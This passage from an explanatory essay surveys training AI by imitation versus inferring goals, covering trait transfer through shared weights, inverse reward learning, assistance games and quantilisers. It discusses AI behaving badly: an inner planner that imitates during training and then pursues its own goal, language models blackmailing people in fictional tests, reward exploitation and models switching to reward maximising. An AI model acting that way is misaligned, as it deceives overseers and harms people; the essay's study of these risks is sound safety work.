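The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let u be the small change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher, and let J be a table of how much each output on the training prompts responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about Ju. A student that starts from the base model and trains to match these outputs, with squared error as the loss, moves its weights in the direction JᵀJu, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is

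u · (JᵀJu) = |Ju|² ≥ 0

So a small training step never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the prompts are about, and usually moves them closer. The calculation doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

This is a different problem from an underdetermined goal. Nobody would infer a love of owls from a list of numbers, and the student didn't need to. It picked up the trait from the data because the two models shared their weights. Human experts share no weights with a language model, so their examples can't pass on traits this way.

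Developers increasingly use examples written by models, however. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write answers under extra instructions, then trained Claude on those answers with the instructions removed. This procedure closely resembles the owl experiment, so some of the improvement they attribute to ethical reasoning may come from statistical traces of the instructions. Training an unrelated model on the same answers would help to separate the two effects, because that model should benefit from the reasoning but not from the traces.

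### Reading a reward out of the examples

If developers could extract the goal that their examples imply, they could inspect it before training on it. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out a standard way to link the two. They treat the expert as someone who seeks reward but also tends to stay close to a default policy π0:

P(y | x) = π0(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

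Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward. The constant λ sets how strongly the expert keeps to the default, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ · log(P(y | x) / π0(y | x)) + λ · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so examples can't reveal it. The inferred reward also depends on the default the analyst assumes. Suppose an expert opens 40% of letters with a certain phrase, and λ is 1. If the default rate is also 40%, the phrase is treated as a habit, and its inferred reward is no higher than that of the alternatives. If the default rate is 4%, its inferred reward is higher by log 16, or about 2.8.

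*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) reduces the ambiguity by considering only rewards built from eight named features. Its method, PARED, describes each answer by its length, its mix of topics, and another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier learns to tell the expert's answers from the model's using these features, their squares and their pairwise products, which gives 44 weights that a person can examine. The reward is log D, where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that an answer came from the expert.

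The expert in the main experiments was another language model, GPT-5.1, which wrote some answers for adults and others for children. On new prompts, the classifier scored a random expert answer above a random answer from a weaker model 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. These scores were less useful for choosing among answers from the same model. The best-scoring of 16 answers beat a randomly chosen alternative in 58% of comparisons, excluding ties. For adults alone, it won 54%, which could be due to chance.

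The method helped more as a training target. The table shows how often the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred the trained version of the small model Qwen2.5-3B to the original, again excluding ties.

| Training method | 4,000 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then a plain average of helpfulness and harmlessness | 73.8% | not given |

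With 4,000 examples, maximising the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores made the fine-tuned model worse, while PARED improved it using the same scores. The examples therefore seem to contain useful information about how to weigh an answer's features against one another. Training can also use this information without an explicit reward. After fine-tuning, a standard method that trains directly on pairs of answers, with the expert's marked as better, reached 82.0%.

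These win rates show that the reward is useful, but not that it is the expert's own. In fact PARED's reward depends on the model it is training. With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, D approaches

D = pE / (pE + pM)

where pE and pM are how often the expert and the model produce answers with those features. When the model matches the expert, D is one half for every answer and the reward is constant, although the expert's goals haven't changed. The classifier measures what still separates the model from the expert. It also can't register anything the expert cares about that affects none of the eight features. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that a small set of features doesn't stop a model from exploiting the reward, and their own study found a shortcut involving length.

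*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) starts with a model that has already been trained on a reward too complicated to read. Its method, Obj-Disco, describes that reward as a weighted combination of objectives in plain language, such as conciseness. It needs the reward's scores and copies of the model saved at different stages of training. In each round, the method finds prompts where the current description predicts the scores badly, and a language model proposes objectives that might explain the errors. The method picks the proposal that reduces the error most, and keeps it only if other language models can score answers reliably from its description and the trained model's score on it changes predictably over training.

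In tests where Chen and colleagues knew the true objectives, the method accounted for over 90% of the reward's behaviour, and it did similarly well on popular open-source reward models. Human participants also judged that its objectives explained more of the final model's behaviour than those from rival methods did. In a case study on safety training, it repeatedly detected that the reward also encouraged a model to discuss illegal acts more freely, which other methods rarely did.

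That is a useful check on an existing reward, but it doesn't recover one from demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning provides no reward scores to explain. Even where scores exist, Obj-Disco searches for objectives that reduce the average error over many prompts. An incentive that matters on one prompt in a thousand barely affects that average, so the description could easily leave it out.

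## Is it safer to copy people or to infer and pursue their goals?

Developers can use human behaviour to train a machine either to imitate people or to infer their goals and pursue them. A machine that imitates people repeats their mistakes, while one that pursues inferred goals may do things that no person would have done.

### Staying within the range of human conduct

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would let humanity die out. A machine that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person, and imitation learning trains a machine to be hard to tell apart from one.

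A learner that pursues an inferred goal can do harmful things the expert never did. Suppose it concludes that the courier cares only about delivery time, then finds a 6-minute route across the school playground. Pursuing that goal would lead it to take the route, whereas a copy of the courier would stay on the road because she has never driven anywhere else.

The safety argument for copying people is stronger for extreme outcomes than for ordinary harm. Some people commit fraud and blackmail, so a faithful copy of people in general might too.

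### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Even an accurate copy makes some mistakes, and a single mistake may do irreversible damage. The usual bounds on copying multiply the chance of a mistake by the largest possible loss in a run, so they guarantee little when that loss is enormous. They also assume that the task restarts, with no damage carried over from one run to the next.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, do without both assumptions. Their imitator starts with a list of possible demonstrators and a weight for each, which it updates whenever it sees the real one act. At every step, it:

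1. selects the most probable models of the demonstrator, keeping each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the more probable ones;
2. gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it;
3. uses the leftover probability to let the demonstrator choose.

Suppose two models of the courier remain. One gives the short road probability 0.9 and the ring road 0.1, and the other gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The imitator takes the short road with probability 0.7 and the ring road with probability 0.1, and it asks the courier on the remaining 20% of mornings. It asks less often as the models' predictions converge. On the first morning of term, the predictions may differ again about whether she would drive past children. The imitator would then ask her, whereas an ordinary clone would drive without asking.

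The main theorem concerns events that the demonstrator would make unlikely. Let p be the probability of some bad event within t steps if she acted throughout. When the imitator acts instead, the probability is at most

t²s / (27 · [log(y / log(1 + y))]³) + α/w

where s = A · (24/w + 12) / α³ and y = (t²s / 27p)^(1/3). Here A is the number of actions and w is the weight that the imitator initially gave to the true demonstrator. The term α/w covers the chance that the true demonstrator ever drops out of the selected models.

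The first term falls to zero as p does, but very slowly, roughly as 1/(log 1/p)³. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the term is below 1 only if p has tens of thousands of zeros after the decimal point, even for a single step. The theorem shows that this kind of protection is possible, but it gives no usable figure.

In a small simulation, the imitator did much better than the bound. It chose restaurants for three travel agency clients, who would quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. With about half a million candidate models, it queried the demonstrator for roughly 490 of some 12,300 recommendations, and no client quit in 20 runs.

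The guarantee requires the true demonstrator to be on the list and α to be well below w, which the designer has to guess. The world must also respond to an action the same way no matter who chose it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that the first requirement is often unrealistic, because a computer model of a person never matches the person exactly.

### Copying part of a plan

Paul Christiano accepts in *Against mimicry* that a machine that "never does anything you wouldn't do" would rule out most catastrophes. But he objects that a machine with different abilities from ours cannot copy us exactly, and its closest copy may be useless.

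In his example, a person stacks blocks in 3 seconds on 95% of trials and knocks the pile over on the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. If the robot knocks the pile over with probability f, it does the same thing as the person on a fraction 0.05 · f of trials, so it matches the person most often by failing every time (f = 1). The designer wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does.

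Copying only part of what a person does can also be dangerous. Suppose the courier parks on a hill, puts a wedge under a wheel and leaves to deliver a parcel. A robot that can do everything except place the wedge may copy the rest, and the van will roll away.

Christiano suggests going back to maximising something, such as an inferred reward or a rater's score for how well the machine reproduces the intended behaviour. That brings back the risk of maximising the wrong thing. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, he proposes that the expert adapt to the machine instead. If a video game player sometimes collects stars and the machine can't, a program that compares them may use star-collecting to identify the human. The machine then tries to collect stars and scores badly, even if it could have scored well without them. The player should stop collecting stars and demonstrate a way of winning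 that the machine can follow.

He makes a similar point about the worry that a copy can never be more capable than its expert. Experts can use AI systems while they demonstrate, so a copy of a person with such help may far exceed an unaided person. Christiano suspects that this could make full use of whatever abilities AI has, but calls it an open question. The copy would also inherit any errors by the AI system that the expert failed to notice. (Averaging out the errors of many experts is another way past the limit.)

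### Could an imitator have goals of its own?

People plan, so a machine that predicts them well probably plans too. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries that the machine will learn to plan slightly differently. A person may plan only so far ahead, or want only so much of something, and the machine may learn to plan without such limits. It might then seek resources or control that no person in its place would have sought.

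Cohen and Hutter reply that training scores a model on how well it predicts all its data. People constantly pass up opportunities that an unlimited planner would take, so human planning and optimal planning are easy to tell apart. A model that treated people as perfect planners in a few contexts and as ordinary humans elsewhere would be needlessly complicated.

This answer works well for a machine trained on a wide range of human behaviour, but less well for one trained on narrow demonstrations. If nothing the courier does today affects tomorrow's deliveries, "save minutes today" and "save minutes for ever" predict the same driving. Krueger is unsure how much the problem matters. He notes that small errors in copying may be harmless, and that designers could restrict the machine to models that don't plan.

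A more elaborate version of the worry is that a planner inside the machine might imitate people during training, so that training doesn't change it, and then pursue its own goal. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training this planner would only be passing on predictions made by another part of the network. A fixed connection could do that, so training should repurpose the planner's weights for something more useful. They admit that this argument is not conclusive.

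They also consider an imitator that continues a story about an AI taking over the world. They argue that no human author knows a plan that would work, so a copy of the author wouldn't produce one either. That seems right for world domination, but not for simpler harms such as blackmail, since a competent novelist can write a blackmail note that would work. Language models have blackmailed people in tests with fictional scenarios, though those models were not pure imitators because developers had also trained them by reinforcement learning.

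### Helping someone whose goals are uncertain

Stuart Russell favours machines that pursue people's goals while remaining uncertain about what those goals are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, models this idea as a game between a human and a robot, now called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot can therefore learn that someone wants coffee without wanting coffee itself. It has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction, because the human's actions are evidence about the reward it is trying to maximise.

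Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an expert who simply performs well is not always the best teacher. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. It initially treats all values of θ as equally likely, and it assumes that the human makes whatever is worth most to her at the time.

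Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she very slightly prefers staples.

| She makes | Worth to her | Robot's estimate of θ | Robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

When θ is 0.49, making two staples is the expert choice and has a suboptimality gap of zero in the demonstration, but the robot learns from it only that θ is below 0.5. Making one of each is better teaching. It has a gap of 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Counting both turns, she should make one of each whenever 1 + 50 is at least 92 · (1 − θ) and at least 92 · θ, so for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). An expert who ignored the robot would do so only when θ is 0.5.

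The paper found the same pattern in a simulated grid with several areas of high reward. The expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the teacher also visited the second best. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did better after watching the teacher than after watching the expert. In a cooking task from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person sometimes waits instead of picking an ingredient, because the ingredient might mislead the robot about the recipe.

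For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a game based on Minecraft. The assistant couldn't see which of over 10^400 possible designs the player wanted. A simulated player working alone completed 71% of the house with 200 building actions. With the assistant, the player completed 80% with 158 actions. Real players also needed fewer actions with its help. They rated it far more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation, and almost as helpful as a human expert.

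This is the best evidence so far that the approach can work at scale. But inferring goals still depended partly on copying, because the assistant had to learn from a model of how players behave, and the most useful models combined imitation of real people with a search for good moves. The researchers also knew the design of every house used in training, whereas no one has a similarly complete description of what people want from life.

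*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) extends these games by letting the human's preferences change from round to round. The whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so the model doesn't cover an assistant that changes what people want.

### Why more data may not reveal what people want

Christiano thinks goal inference is promising but rests on an optimistic assumption. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, but Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

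His reason is that a more accurate model of behaviour only brings the learner closer to copying the person. To do better than her, the learner must decide which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and a more accurate model doesn't identify them. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". Simple error models work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts they will work for designing a city or running a company. The impossibility result for unknown planners supports his view.

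Better models of human error are a partial answer. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person as planning a little, acting and then planning again. Its method can infer a person's goal even when they fail to reach it. It covers mistakes caused by limited planning, but people make many other kinds.

An error in the inferred goal does more harm when the learner has more options. A learner that wrongly thinks the courier cares only about time loses the equivalent of 16 minutes by driving past the school during term instead of taking the 14-minute ring road. Suppose it can also cross the playground in 6 minutes, which she would mind as much as losing another 1,000 minutes. It will take that route, and the loss will rise to 992 minutes even though its idea of her goal is no worse than before. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues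 (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, cite a more general result: where resources are limited, maximising only some of what people care about can make the rest arbitrarily bad.

Supporters of assistance games can reply that an uncertain machine would ask before crossing a playground. But it would ask only while its estimates left some chance that the courier would object. If its model of human error is wrong, more data can make it confident in the wrong goal. For example, a learner that has wrongly become certain that the courier enjoys her Friday detours won't ask about them.

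### Choosing from the best of what people do

A machine could also use an inferred reward to choose only among actions that people already take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantiliser, a version of this by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. It ranks human actions by the inferred reward, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by how often people take it.

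Let D(a) be the probability that a person takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser does. Keeping the top fraction q and rescaling it to add up to 1 multiplies each probability by at most 1/q. So if c(a) is the harm from each action, and harm is never negative,

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

With q = 0.1, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most ten times the expected harm if a person acted. For example, if one recorded trip in a thousand crosses the playground and that route ranks first, a maximiser crosses it on every trip, while the quantiliser crosses it on one trip in a hundred.

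The same calculation shows that a near-optimal expert limits how badly the quantiliser can do. For a single decision, the expert's gap Δ is how much worse her actions are, on average, than the best one. The quantiliser then falls short of the best policy by at most Δ/q on average, however wrong the inferred reward is. If only time counts, the courier's Δ is 0.4 minutes, so the limit for q = 0.1 is 4 minutes. A quantiliser that wrongly ranks the ring road first reaches this limit, because exactly a tenth of the courier's trips use that road.

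The bound assumes that the demonstrators rarely cause serious harm in the situations where the machine will act. They don't have to be skilful, but ten times the average harm they cause must be acceptable. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, writes that the demonstrators must teach through their behaviour whatever the designer leaves out of the stated reward.

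Good that the reward omits can also mask harm in the demonstrations. Suppose couriers check on an elderly customer on nine trips in ten, which is worth 1 point each time, and drive dangerously fast on the tenth, which loses 9 points. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless, but a quantiliser that ranks trips by speed and keeps the top tenth loses 9 points every time. Carey's version of the theorem covers this case if the unmeasured good has an upper limit.

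The tenfold limit can fail on a long task. If the machine draws from the top tenth separately at each of forty deliveries, a harmful sequence of forty actions can become up to 10^40 times as likely. To keep the limit, the machine must rank and draw complete rounds of forty deliveries.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks where the stated reward was a poor guide to the real aim. In one, a jumping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a program that maximised that reward fell over. The quantilisers beat the maximisers in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the jumping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task to which the useful guarantee applied. They fell short of imitation partly because they had to learn from a limited sample of human play.

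*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises two further objections. Lowering q seems to improve performance until it suddenly leads to disaster, so a designer will be tempted to lower it too far. A quantiliser also has no particular reason to build successors that are quantilisers. MIRI argues, as a partial answer to the second objection, that people rarely hand their decisions to a maximiser, so a quantiliser would rarely do so either.

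The tenfold limit applies to people's real behaviour, but a machine usually has only a learned copy of it. If no courier would ever cross the playground, a quantiliser based on couriers' real behaviour would never cross it either. But a copy learned from too few examples to rule this out may give crossing a probability of 0.001, and a quantiliser based on that copy may cross on one trip in a hundred.

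Cohen, Bengio and colleagues found a similar weakness in a method developers use to train language models, reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving far from a base model that predicts human text. They prove that more data helps surprisingly little if the base model is an ideal Bayesian predictor. Such a predictor must give meaningful probability to the hypothesis that people behave normally until some new kind of event occurs and then do whatever earns the most reward, because that rule is short and fits everything seen so far. New kinds of events keep occurring, so the trained model can switch to maximising reward and incur only a small penalty, even if no human would ever behave that way. In an experiment with the language model Mixtral, they found bad but not catastrophic behaviour of the kind the theory predicts.

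To fix this, they propose using the imitator that asks for help as the base model. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible model, so it rules out the playground if even one of those models does. They cannot test this yet, because the exact method requires far too much computation and nobody has a good enough approximation.
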